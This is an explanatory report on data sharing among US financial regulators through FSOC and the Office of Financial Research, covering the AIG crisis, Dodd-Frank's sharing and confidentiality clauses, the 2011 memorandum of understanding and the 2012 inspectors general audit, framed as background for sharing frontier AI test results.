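# Data sharing among US financial regulators through FSOC and the Office of Financial Research, and its lessons for findings about frontier AI

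## Why Congress created FSOC and the Office of Financial Research

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a body of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the Treasury, collects data and does research for FSOC and its member agencies, the federal agencies whose heads sit on the council. Congress created both in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. During that crisis, no regulator could work out which firms owed money to which others, so nobody in government could confidently predict what would happen if a particular firm failed.

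Part of the problem was that the United States divides supervision by type of firm or market, and each agency sees the records of the type it supervises. State officials supervise insurance companies, several federal agencies divide responsibility for banks, and others oversee securities and futures trading. Hedge funds did not have to report their holdings in detail until after the crisis. Financial contracts can cross these boundaries. A bank can buy protection from an insurer's subsidiary against losses on mortgage bonds while lending to a hedge fund that holds the same bonds, and no single supervisor will have the records of all three firms.

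### What each regulator knew about AIG

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with customers in more than 130 countries, and by late 2007 two of its businesses were losing money on American mortgages. One lent out securities owned by AIG's life insurance companies and took cash as collateral. AIG invested most of that cash in mortgage bonds, but had to pay it back if the borrowers returned the securities. The other, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance. AIG promised to cover losses on complicated mortgage investments that banks and other firms held, and it had to hand over cash as collateral when those investments lost value or when AIG's own condition worsened. A fall in mortgage values could therefore force AIG to find cash for both businesses at the same time.

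State regulators supervised AIG's life insurance companies. A deregulation law barred them from regulating the swaps, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) account of the official inquiry into the crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal supervisor of savings banks, had main responsibility for Financial Products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. OTS supervised AIG as a whole only because AIG owned a savings bank. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not supervise AIG.

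*Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, is the fullest record of what regulators told each other about AIG. In October 2007, the lead state regulator for AIG's life insurance companies met their managers about growing losses in securities lending, but did not tell the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) or the Federal Reserve. In November, at a meeting OTS held for AIG's supervisors, the state regulator privately told OTS that unrealized losses had reached about $1 billion. According to the state regulator, OTS did not mention its own concern at the time about whether AIG's Financial Products unit was realistically valuing the investments it had guaranteed.

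That silence mattered because the state regulator was partly reassured by a promise from AIG's parent company to cover up to $5 billion of the lending losses. The parent could pay only with the cash it had left, and Financial Products was the business most likely to use that cash up.

GAO found that neither OTS nor state regulators spoke to the Federal Reserve about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York followed the company through public information. In late May they planned a meeting with OTS to learn how much cash AIG might need for the swaps, and the meeting took place on August 11. On September 16 the Federal Reserve Board authorized a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion. Federal commitments to the company eventually reached $182.3 billion.

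Some of this account relies on what the state regulator remembered afterwards, and AIG told the auditors that it had thoroughly disclosed its lending losses by the third quarter of 2007. In January 2008, the New York Fed's president received a private research firm's estimates of AIG's losses on mortgage bonds and swaps. But in September, officials still lacked a reliable estimate of how much cash AIG would need, and how soon.

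### Gaps that sharing could not have closed

Agencies each had some of the information about AIG and did not pass it on, but in other cases the information was missing or nobody could combine it. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and was party to more than 900,000 derivatives contracts when it went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, according to Fleming and Sarkar, two economists at the New York Fed. A month earlier, the New York Fed was still asking what exposures those contracts created. Lehman's trading partners struggled to add up their own exposure to the firm. The Office of Financial Research later attributed part of the difficulty to the lack of any industry-wide standard for identifying the parties to a transaction, which made records from two sources hard to match even when somebody had both.

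Some firms did not know their own positions. *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk* (Feldberg, 2020) reports that Citigroup could not answer simple questions about its company-wide exposure to subprime mortgages. Agencies could not have obtained that figure by sharing data with each other, because the bank itself did not have it. Regulators also had little information about some markets, most importantly the market for repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans in which the borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back. In *Equipping financial regulators with the tools necessary to monitor systemic risk*, Tarullo (2010), then a Federal Reserve governor, told senators that regulators had too little data to determine how much borrowing there was in the financial system or where it was. They also lacked authority to collect data from unregulated firms.

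Missing data was only part of the failure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the independent panel that investigated the crisis, agreed that officials had no "clear grasp" of the system they oversaw. But it rejected the view that they had lacked the power to protect it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital, and the New York Fed could have reined in Citigroup, but the panel concluded that they chose not to. Better information would have helped with AIG and Lehman, though it would not by itself have made officials act.

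### The council

Some reformers wanted a single new regulator for risks to the whole financial system. The Treasury instead proposed a council of the existing agencies. The Senate Banking Committee's *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) summarizes hearings in which witnesses supported the idea. One witness, the former bank regulator Eugene Ludwig, argued that no agency was well suited to regulate these risks alone.

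FSOC has 15 members, whom the U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* lists. Ten have a vote:

- the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council;
- the heads of the Federal Reserve Board, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervise banks and credit unions;
- the heads of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversee markets;
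- the heads of the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau;
- an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints.

Five more members advise without voting: the directors of the OFR and the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, and one state official each for insurance, banking and securities.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the voting members. The most important need a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore veto them. Only the head of each agency can cast its vote, even if a commission runs the agency, and the other commissioners have no right to attend Council meetings. SEC commissioners reportedly complained about this in 2014, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) recounts.

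The chair may also exclude the nonvoting members from a discussion, if the member agencies vote for it, when this is necessary to protect "the free exchange of confidential supervisory information". The nonvoting members include a state insurance commissioner, whom the council can exclude even though state insurance regulators held part of the information about AIG in 2007.

When FSOC sees a danger, it can recommend that a member agency act, or tell Congress that no agency has the authority to, but it cannot regulate firms itself, for example by ordering a bank to hold more capital or forbidding a product. In its first 15 years, it used its formal power to recommend new rules to an agency once, for money market funds in 2012. Its strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress could threaten the financial system.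 It has designated four companies, including AIG, and none has been under designation since 2018. Day to day, the council can bring agencies together and gather what they know, so its usefulness depends heavily on what they are willing to tell it.

### The research office

The idea for the OFR came from a volunteer group of academics and others who campaigned for a "National Institute of Finance". By its own account, the group never formally organized or raised any money. Mendelowitz and Liechty (2010) made the group's case to the Senate, arguing that the government lacked the data and analytical skill to watch for risks to the whole financial system. Congress adopted most of the group's design but put the office in the Treasury rather than making it independent. The President appoints its director for a six-year term, with the Senate's consent.

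The law gave the OFR two parts, which the U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* describes. The Data Center collects, checks and keeps data from member agencies, commercial vendors, public sources and financial companies, and makes them available to the council and its member agencies. The Research and Analysis Center develops measures of risk across the system, investigates disruptions in the markets and evaluates stress tests, which are exercises that estimate how firms would fare in a severe downturn. The office has since added a Technology Center to run its computing, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*

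The Treasury funds FSOC and the Office of Financial Research by charging assessments to bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $250 billion in assets, and to any company that FSOC has designated. The money does not pass through Congress's annual spending bills, but the office has still faced repeated cuts.

Tarullo, by contrast, had argued that the agency responsible for a firm or market should collect its data whenever possible, because that agency's staff know how to interpret the data. Congress partly accepted this argument by requiring the OFR to rely on data other regulators already hold whenever it can. This spared firms duplicate paperwork, but it meant the new office would often have to ask other agencies for records they had reasons not to share.

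### Why firms and agencies guard the data

The two most important kinds of record here are confidential supervisory information and position data. Confidential supervisory information is non-public information that a regulator obtains or produces while examining a financial firm, such as an examiner's judgment that a bank has misvalued its loans. Position data are records of what a firm holds and owes at a given moment. The legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established*, includes the identity of the firm's counterparties (the other sides of its contracts) and the value the firm puts on each position. Position data therefore show who owes what to whom, which is the information a competitor would most like to have.

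The oldest fear about sharing confidential bank data is that a leak could start a run. After rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, 2008, more and more counterparties refused to deal with it because they expected it to fail, which made failure more likely. A leaked examination report could set off the same cycle at a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

Traders can also profit from confidential information about other firms. Someone who learns that a fund must soon sell a large holding can sell first and leave the fund with a worse price, which is called front-running. *Remarks by Under Secretary for Domestic Finance Nellie Liang* (Liang, 2023) described a plan to publish individual trades in US government bonds that would cap the trade sizes shown and delay publication, partly for this reason. Hedge funds raised the same concern before the Dodd-Frank Act. Their representative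 accepted that a regulator might demand any information it needed from important funds, but on a confidential basis (Hamilton, 2009). To limit this danger, Congress required that OFR staff who have seen such data be barred from working for or advising financial companies for a year afterwards.

Sharing may also make banks less candid. Examiners learn a good deal from what a bank's staff choose to tell them, and a bank has a reason to admit less if it expects another agency's enforcement lawyers to see its admissions. This argument rests on incentives, and how much banks would actually hold back is hard to measure. Congress nonetheless accepted a version of the argument when it let FSOC exclude nonvoting members from its meetings.

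Agencies also have self-interested reasons for not sharing data. Feldberg, a former OFR official and so not a neutral source, says they are protecting their turf. In support, he quotes Federal Reserve governor Randal Quarles, who told a seminar that "the more data is shared, the more people will have an opinion", and that those opinions might differ from the views of the people in charge.

All of these worries grow with onward sharing, in which information is passed on after the first agency receives it. Each added recipient can see more of the system and is another possible source of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that every holder of a file has an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of it in a given year. With ten holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. The benefit rises much less evenly. In November 2007, one more conversation between OTS and the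 state insurance regulators might have been worth more than a dozen others, but nobody could have identified it beforehand.

Tarullo wanted a presumption in favor of making information widely available, with protection for proprietary and supervisory records, while Liang spoke of sharing among regulators with a "need to know". Liang's rule is safer for the firms, but someone has to judge who needs to know. In AIG's case that would have been OTS, whose staff would have had to recognize that a question about the value of swaps also concerned life insurance.

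People who design government access to the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face the same choice. They must decide how many agencies will receive a test result before anyone can be sure which of them needs it. Fully understanding the result may require information that another agency holds, but the result may also be dangerous in the wrong hands.

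## What the Dodd-Frank Act allows agencies to share, and on what conditions

Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act contains most of the rules for data that pass through FSOC and the OFR. A financial company must report to the OFR when the office orders it to, and the OFR must make its data available to the member agencies that need them. Member agencies may give data to the council but are not required to, although they already hold much of what the council wants to know.

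### What an agency may give the council

Section 112(d), codified under *Council authority* in the U.S. Code, lets FSOC request any information it needs from its member agencies, the OFR and the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office. Under a separate clause, those bodies "are authorized to submit" information to the council "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

The first phrase prevents an agency from citing a confidentiality statute to refuse a request from FSOC. The agency can still refuse for other reasons, because "authorized" permits it to share information but does not require it to. Under the same section, FSOC "shall" collect information from member agencies and help them share it with each other. Those duties bind only FSOC, so agencies do not have to provide the information.

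Suppose FSOC had existed in November 2007, with AIG's federal supervisor, OTS, as a member, and had asked OTS about its concerns with the company. OTS could lawfully have described its doubts about how Financial Products valued the investments it had guaranteed. It could also have withheld them, as it did from the state regulator. If FSOC had not asked, section 112(d) would not have required OTS to mention them.

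Congress did give officials two yearly chances to name, and so embarrass, an agency that refuses to share data. Each voting member of FSOC must sign a statement to Congress that either affirms that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability or lists the steps still needed. The OFR's director must also testify, and the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office* bars other officials from requiring to review that testimony first. But the Congressional Research Service found that Congress has not always held the required hearings, particularly the OFR's, and that the office had lacked a permanent director since 2022.

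FSOC must also collect information from state regulators, but the permission to share information despite other laws covers only the member agencies, the OFR and the Federal Insurance Office. So a state insurance department with worrying figures about a life insurer must still check whether the laws that apply to it allow it to share them.

The override also does not cover files that one agency sends directly to another. *Cooperation of agencies in making information available*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets the general rule for those, which is that a federal agency may pass on information it has collected if the disclosure is "not inconsistent with applicable law". A statute that forbids the SEC to show a record to the Federal Reserve therefore still applies, even though the SEC could lawfully send the same record to FSOC, where the Federal Reserve's chair has a seat.

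A reluctant agency could even dispute whether the override covers the OFR, since section 112(d) authorizes submissions "to the Council". The argument is weak, because the OFR collects data on the council's behalf and Congress listed member agencies first among the sources of those data. But the provisions on the OFR's data collection do not repeat the "notwithstanding" clause, and a lawyer could cite that omission to try to delay a transfer.

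In 2022, Congress passed a law on common data standards for these agencies but did not change the arrangement for sharing data. According to the statutory notes in the U.S. Code, nothing in the law requires the agencies to amend their rules on sharing nonpublic information, including confidential supervisory information.

### What the OFR can demand from companies

The OFR has firmer powers over companies. Under section 154, it may require reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market or activity in which it takes part, threatens financial stability. The decision to require these reports can be made by FSOC, or by the OFR's director in consultation with FSOC. The office must also collect position and transaction data, on a schedule the director sets.

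If a company refuses to hand over data, the director of the Office of Financial Research can issue a subpoena under section 153. The director must first find in writing that the office needs the data for its work and has coordinated with the company's main regulator. A federal district court can order the company to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses.

The subpoena works only against financial companies, so the OFR cannot use it on a member agency. This matters because the office must coordinate with a company's regulators, and use what they already hold if it can, before requiring a report. If the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already holds a bank's trading positions, the OFR must go first to the Comptroller, who can refuse, and only afterwards to the bank, which cannot. (Congress wrote a separate sharing rule for Form PF, the confidential report on hedge funds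 and other private funds that their advisers file with the SEC.)

The Office of Financial Research's (OFR) power over companies also has a geographic limit. Its *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), a rule on repo reporting, defines a "financial company" as one organized under US federal or state law, which excludes the US branches of foreign banks. FSOC, acting through the OFR, can also require reports from bank holding companies and nonbank financial companies, including foreign ones. Before requiring reports from a foreign company, the OFR must consult the company's home regulator where appropriate and rely, whenever possible, on information that regulator already collects.

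If FSOC still cannot tell whether a US nonbank company is a threat, it may ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company. As with data, Congress wrote that the Federal Reserve "is authorized" to conduct the examination, so the Federal Reserve may decline.

Shared data are of little use if agencies cannot match their records, which was part of the problem with Lehman. The OFR may therefore write rules that standardize the types and formats of data that agencies collect for FSOC, and member agencies must implement them. If an agency has not done so within three years of a final rule's publication, the OFR has the unusual power to act in its place and apply the rule to the companies it supervises. But the agency may still collect data in whatever format it requires, so if it refuses to adopt the standard, its companies could have to file the same information in two formats.

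### How data leave the OFR

Section 153 lets the OFR share data with FSOC, the member agencies and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Commerce Department office that compiles national economic statistics. Section 154 makes some of this sharing mandatory. The OFR's Data Center "shall" make its data available to FSOC and the member agencies "as necessary to support their regulatory responsibilities". The OFR has no equivalent claim on the agencies' data.

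Congress did not specify who decides what is necessary. It is probably the OFR's director, who has "sole discretion" under section 152 over how to carry out the office's duties. As is usual with need-to-know rules, an agency cannot explain why its work depends on a record until it knows roughly what the record contains. The Data Center must keep a catalog of the companies and financial instruments in its data, but an agency could learn from it only that a company is included, not that the company's figures are alarming.

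After consulting the member agencies, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) can release some of the data to the public if the release protects confidential business information and poses no significant threat to the financial system. In its repo rule, the OFR promised to publish only anonymized, aggregated or otherwise masked data, not raw records. Some commenters thought even aggregated data might reveal a company's proprietary information, depending on when and how the OFR released it.

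### Conditions that travel with the data

FSOC, the OFR and the member agencies must keep confidential any data submitted under Title I. This is the broadest condition in the act and the vaguest, since Congress did not specify what keeping data confidential involves.

The rule on legal privilege is more precise. A company can normally withhold certain documents, such as advice from its lawyers, from its opponents in a lawsuit, but it may lose that right if it shows the documents to an outsider. Under Section 112(d), submitting nonpublic data to FSOC or the OFR does not waive any federal or state privilege, so a company cannot object that cooperating would expose its files in court.

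Data shared under the Dodd-Frank Act remains subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records. To withhold the data, an agency must find an exemption that fits. The exemptions cover, for example, confidential commercial information and bank examination reports. People can send requests to any agency that has a copy, so sharing the data increases the number of agencies that may receive them.

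For data that the OFR shares, section 153 adds two stricter conditions. The recipient must keep the data at least as secure as the OFR does, and it may not share them with any person or body without FSOC's permission.

That second condition differs from originator control, under which information may not be shared further without the consent of the agency or company it came from. FSOC normally decides by majority vote, so if the SEC gave data to the OFR, which passed them to the Federal Reserve, the other members could outvote the SEC on sharing them further. The company that the data describe has no vote.

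### Rules for the people who see the data

The one-year bar on OFR staff joining financial companies depends on the data they have seen rather than on their job titles. The Treasury Department's *Supplemental Standards for Ethical Conduct for Employees* (2011), the interim rule that put section 152(g) into effect, counts the year from when the employee last had access to the data for official work. An analyst who last had access six months before leaving waits six more months. A researcher who saw only masked or aggregated data does not have to wait. An analyst who saw only banking data must stay out of banking for a year, but can get a waiver to join another part of the industry immediately.

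Some data also become outdated. In one of the Treasury's examples, an employee last saw mutual fund holdings six months before leaving and can take a job immediately, because the funds have traded so much since then that the information no longer reveals anything. Before granting a waiver, the ethics official must also consider whether it would make companies less willing to give data to the OFR.

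The bar in section 152(g) does not apply to an SEC or Federal Reserve analyst who reads the same records. The Federal Reserve has a separate rule, *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* in the Code of Federal Regulations, but it covers senior examiners, not everyone who has read sensitive records. When the OFR shares data more widely, it therefore increases the number of people who know a company's positions and can work for a competitor without violating section 152(g).

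A broader criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, often called the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority, including trade secrets and confidential figures on a company's income, profits, losses and spending. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison or both. When one federal agency shares information with another, the U.S. Code holds staff at the receiving agency to the same disclosure laws and penalties as staff at the agency that first obtained it.

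### One record, from a fund to a state regulator

The repo rule provides an example of how these clauses apply to a single record. It covers repos that two parties arrange directly, without a clearinghouse. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, built up large exposures in this market. It had 75 counterparties, many of which reportedly did not know its total exposure.

Suppose a hedge fund borrows $90 million in this way from the US branch of a foreign bank and hands over corporate bonds worth $100 million. The fund's adviser is an American firm whose funds together owe, on an average day, more than $10 billion on such loans from lenders that are not securities brokers or dealers, so the rule covers it. Firms of this kind had to comply from June 30, 2025, according to the Office of Financial Research's *OFR Extends NCCBR Compliance Date* (2025).

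By 11 a.m. on the next business day, the fund's adviser must send the OFR a record of the loan. The record has 32 items, including the names of the lender and the borrower, the interest rate, the bonds and the $10 million gap between their value and the loan. Section 154 authorizes the OFR to demand this record. The bank's branch does not have to report the loan because it is not a "financial company", so the OFR will learn of it only from the adviser.

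The OFR also had to coordinate with other regulators before it could require such records. One commenter objected that fund advisers already reported extensively on their counterparties on Form PF. The office replied that it had found no other daily collection of individual trades in this market. If an adviser refused to file, the director could subpoena the records under section 153.

The Federal Reserve, an FSOC member agency that helps to supervise the foreign bank's branch, asks the OFR for the record. Under Section 154, the OFR must provide it if the Federal Reserve needs it for that supervision. Under Section 153, the Federal Reserve must then protect the record as securely as the OFR does and may not share it unless FSOC agrees.

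Under section 153, a member agency needs FSOC's permission to pass on data it received from the OFR, which takes six votes if all ten voting members are in office. A state insurance department might discover that an insurer it supervises has also lent to the fund, and ask the Federal Reserve what else the fund owes. The Federal Reserve could not answer from the OFR's record until FSOC agreed. State regulators needed similar information in 2007, when they relied on a promise from AIG's parent without knowing what Financial Products might cost it. Even if the state's own insurance commissioner were a nonvoting member of FSOC and already knew about the loan, the commissioner would seem to need the same permission before telling the department's staff.

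If Federal Reserve examiners had already found the same $90 million loan in the bank branch's books, Section 153 would not govern their record of it, because the OFR did not supply that record. The Federal Reserve could decide under its own rules whether to share it with the state, but would still need FSOC's permission to share the record it got from the OFR.

### Gaps in the text

The strictest conditions therefore depend on the route the data took, not on how sensitive the data are. Data that an agency gives FSOC directly are another example, because the equal-security clause and the ban on onward sharing cover only what the OFR shares. If the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sends a bank examination report straight to the council, section 112(d) requires the council to keep it confidential but sets no level of security. In 2011 the agencies addressed some of these gaps in a memorandum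 of understanding, a written agreement on how they would use and protect shared information.

The clause requires a member agency to match the OFR's security when it receives data from the office, but it does not require the OFR to match the security of an agency that gives it data. The OFR's director must only ensure that the data are "kept secure and protected against unauthorized disclosure". An agency with better security than the OFR's therefore has a reasonable ground for hesitating to share data, and it can decline because section 112(d) imposes no duty to share. The standard for recipients is also relative, so an agency could meet it easily if the OFR's own security were poor.

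Sections 112, 153 and 154 also don't assign anyone to check whether recipients comply. When a commenter on the repo rule asked which security protocols would protect the data, the Office of Financial Research cited its duties under Dodd-Frank and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires federal agencies to protect information in proportion to the harm a breach would cause. The office said it would also require agencies receiving confidential business data to use appropriate protections, but it did not explain how it would check that they did.

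The OFR's obvious remedy is to stop sending data to a careless agency. But section 154 requires the OFR to provide what agencies need for their work, so a director who cut off an agency would have to argue that the security condition takes priority over that duty. That seems the better reading, since Congress attached the condition to any data the OFR shares, but the text does not settle the question.

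These sections also set no penalty for an agency that loses data or shares them without permission. The Trade Secrets Act applies to individuals, not agencies. According to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government must prove that a federal employee disclosed confidential information and knew that a law, regulation or official policy forbade it. It would therefore be hard to convict an official who carelessly left records on a badly protected server from which a hacker stole them. A state insurance official who leaked the fund's record would not meet the test either, because they are not a federal employee.

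Prosecutions under this section of the U.S. Code are rare. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research center at Syracuse University, listed two across all federal agencies for fiscal year 2026, though its count may not cover the whole year. The number could be low because employees seldom leak business secrets, or because the government seldom catches or charges those who do.

Congress also left open how the conditions apply to a derived product, meaning a total, score or summary that an agency makes from confidential records and shares in their place. Suppose the Federal Reserve adds up the fund's loans using the OFR's data and tells the state insurance department only that the fund's borrowing has doubled. A strict reading of section 153 would count this as sharing the OFR's data because the statement is based on that data, while a looser reading would not because the Federal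 Reserve shared none of the underlying records.

The 2011 employment rule gives the looser reading some support, because the Treasury considered masked and aggregated data harmless enough to exempt staff who had seen nothing else. But it defined masked data as data altered so that nobody can attribute them to a particular company. A warning about an unnamed fund would not help the state insurance department, which needs to know whether that fund owes money to the insurer it supervises.

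## How FSOC members agreed to handle one another's confidential information

The Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC, the OFR and the member agencies to keep shared data confidential, but Congress left them to decide how. They set the terms in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) that took effect on April 15, 2011. Every member of the council signed it, including the nonvoting state officials. In essence, each agency promised to protect the data it received with the safeguards it already had.

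A year later, federal inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, examined those safeguards. They found that the agencies labeled and handled sensitive records differently, and warned that a crisis could make some records so sensitive that the existing protections would be inadequate.

### What the members promised

Much of what is public about the MOU comes from *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Controls over Non-public Information* (2012), by the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO). CIGFO is made up of the inspectors general of the main financial agencies. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act, partly to oversee FSOC.

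The MOU applies to any data, information or reports that members submit, receive or share in connection with the work of FSOC or the OFR. It covers information in any form, so a remark at a meeting has the same protection as a spreadsheet. Members must presume that anything they exchange under the MOU is confidential.

This definition depends on why the information was shared, not on how much harm it could do. An agency's comments on a draft rule and a list of a failing bank's creditors both count as "non-public information". (The SEC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), an agreement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has a similar definition but excludes anything already available for public inspection.) A broad definition saves members from arguing over whether a record qualifies, but a recipient cannot tell from it whether a record needs encryption and a locked room or only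 ordinary discretion.

The MOU closes one gap in the statute by also limiting onward sharing of records that an agency sends directly to the council rather than through the OFR. According to GAO's *Financial Stability* (2012), members may not share non-public information with anyone outside the member agencies, except support staff specified in the MOU.

Like section 153, the MOU could prevent a warning from reaching a state regulator that needs it. Under the MOU as GAO describes it, a commissioner from Missouri who learned at the council that a Texas insurer was in trouble could not tell the Texas insurance department.

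Treasury officials and FSOC staff gave GAO a different reason for having an MOU. They said that without one, people would be afraid to share information at all, because disclosing certain supervisory information could carry severe penalties. The MOU, they said, assured staff that they would not face those penalties if they followed its terms. Section 112(d) already authorized agencies to submit information to the council, but an examiner may not want to risk their career on their own reading of a statute, and a signed agreement is easier to rely on.

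Signing the MOU also gave the state officials, who are nonvoting members, access to FSOC's records. Under the *Rules of Organization of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2010), amended in 2018, voting members may see all of the council's books, records and data. Nonvoting members may ask the staff for information and briefings, but may see the records themselves only after entering into an MOU or a similar agreement.

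### When an outsider asks for a record

Each member promised in the MOU to take "all steps reasonably necessary" to preserve legal privileges and claims of confidentiality. If a journalist requests a shared record under the Freedom of Information Act, that presumably means claiming any exemption that applies.

FSOC set out in a separate regulation who decides whether to release records that came from other agencies. It issued the first version, FSOC's *Implementation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2012), about a year after the MOU took effect. The current version appears in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Freedom of Information* (2017). When FSOC receives a request for a record that came from a federal agency, it refers the request to that agency to decide. If the record came from a state agency, FSOC decides itself, after notifying the state and giving it a chance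 to comment or assert a privilege.

A federal agency therefore has something close to originator control over the public release of records it gave the council, while a state can only object. This difference gives state regulators another reason to hesitate before sharing with FSOC.

### An agreement that relies on each agency's controls

The MOU's weak point was the phrase "reasonably necessary". CIGFO observed that the agreement in effect relied on each member's own controls and assumed all members knew which steps were reasonably necessary, both inside their offices and when sending information to each other.

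The council had good reasons to write the agreement that way. It needed one quickly, and its members were independent agencies with their own security rules. The Treasury Secretary had acknowledged that neither the chair nor FSOC as a whole could force them to adopt compatible policies. Staff at the member agencies also told GAO that their policies differed because the firms they regulated did. Still, an agency with strict controls had no assurance that its records would be as safe at another agency.

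### How the inspectors general carried out the audit

In December 2011 Jon Rymer, the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed that CIGFO examine how FSOC protected non-public information. The resulting audit, CIGFO's first of the council, ran from February to May 2012 and covered 11 federal bodies: the Treasury, the eight other agencies whose heads vote on the council, the OFR and the Federal Insurance Office.

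The auditors used a questionnaire drawn mostly from the government's standard catalog of security controls. Each agency's inspector general put the questions to that agency's managers, who answered in interviews or in writing and named the policies they relied on. The inspectors general asked for clarification where needed and then compared the answers.

They did not test whether any control worked or suited the risk, or whether staff followed it. The results therefore show how the agencies described their rules. An agency that had a written encryption requirement but ignored it would have looked better than one that routinely encrypted everything without a written policy.

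The audit also left out the independent insurance expert and the three state officials. The Treasury later explained that the insurance expert and two advisers worked on Treasury computer systems, which answers the concern for that member but not for the state officials. CIGFO understood that the state officials had already received non-public information. It also noted that the state members could change every two years, so a new member might not keep the precautions a predecessor had taken.

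At the time, members had exchanged little beyond material on new rules and routine council business. The auditors expected that to change soon. From July 2012, the largest banks had to file resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how to wind the company down if it failed. The OFR was also expanding its own data collection and analysis.

### Seven labels and six differences in handling

The agencies used seven different markings for non-public information:

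- Confidential
- Sensitive But Unclassified
- Controlled Unclassified
- Sensitive
- Business Sensitive
- Restricted
- Predecisional

Each marking called for particular precautions at the agency that applied it, but another agency's staff could not know what those were. CIGFO asked whether one agency's "sensitive" meant the same as another's "predecisional", and whether the same controls applied to both. "Predecisional" describes a stage in making a decision rather than how sensitive a record is, so a predecisional memo could be harmless or highly sensitive. A recipient who underestimated the precautions required might email the record unprotected, and one who overestimated them might keep it from a colleague who needed it.

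Four bank and credit union regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had already dealt with this problem through a joint task force on sharing electronic information, under an older body called the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. Those agencies do similar work and exchange records routinely, but FSOC also includes market regulators and state officials, who had less practice reading a bank supervisor's labels.

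The auditors then listed the six most common differences in how agencies handled the information once they had it. These concerned conversations, employees' investments, contractors, encryption, meetings, and records of what each agency had sent and received.

Some agencies forbade staff to discuss non-public information on cell phones, while others had no explicit rules about spoken communication. This matters because FSOC does much of its work by talking. Its bylaws let members join meetings by telephone if there are "appropriate security measures", and it had already held a teleconference about MF Global, a brokerage that collapsed in 2011.

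Some agencies barred employees and their families from trading securities while the employee had important non-public information about those securities. Others relied on the general federal ethics rules. Only some agencies had specific policies on when to encrypt information.

The difference in record-keeping may have been the most serious, though CIGFO did not rank the differences. One agency was starting a formal system to track what it sent to and received from FSOC and the OFR, but most had no such system. If a shared record leaked, an agency without a log would struggle to find out who had received it. Federal security law also requires the agency that owns information to ensure that proper controls protect it even after a transfer, which is hard to do for records the agency has lost track of.

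The agencies ranged from those with robust policies to those with few. CIGFO did not publish which were which, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies with the weakest policies also received the most sensitive data.

### What the federal impact levels measure

The federal agencies did have one common framework. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act, each must rate its information and systems by the harm that would follow if someone disclosed, altered, destroyed or cut off access to the information. "Low" means limited harm, "moderate" serious harm, and "high" severe or catastrophic harm. The agency that owns the information chooses the level, and each level requires a minimum set of controls.

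Agencies could protect information with the same rating differently, because each decided how to meet the minimum requirements and could exceed them. A system that holds information at several levels must meet the requirements for the highest level. A single file rated "high" could therefore require an agency to upgrade an entire system, which gives officials a reason to avoid that rating or decline the file.

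The scale is also poorly suited to financial data. CIGFO summarized the standard as measuring harm to an agency's operations, assets or personnel, but the main danger of a leaked examination report is a run on the bank, which falls outside all three categories. The Treasury read the scale more broadly in its reply to the audit, describing "high" data as data whose release could have a catastrophic effect on the financial system. An agency that took the narrower reading could give the same examination report a lower rating and still follow the standard.

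### Records that become more dangerous in a crisis

All the federal members were handling information at the moderate level in 2012. Nearly all thought that level would remain appropriate for the new information they would produce or provide under the Dodd-Frank Act. One agency, which CIGFO did not name, disagreed, saying that information it could give FSOC might be at the high level under certain economic circumstances.

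Information can become more dangerous to leak even if its contents stay the same. For example, in 2006, leaking a file that showed how much cash each of AIG's trading partners could demand from it would have embarrassed the company and helped its competitors. After the downgrades of September 2008, leaking the same file could have hastened AIG's collapse.

The OFR, the Federal Insurance Office and FSOC's staff office also warned that they could not rule out needing stronger security for information they developed in the future. This is a particular concern for derived products. A chart of which large firms would fail together, assembled from moderate-level records at five agencies, could do more damage than any of those records alone.

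Upgrading would cost money and take time. Even if the Treasury built a highly secure system and let other agencies log in, those agencies would need extra protections of their own if their staff could download or print records. The auditors were concerned that an economic shock could raise information to the high level and require agencies to exchange it before they had put those protections in place.

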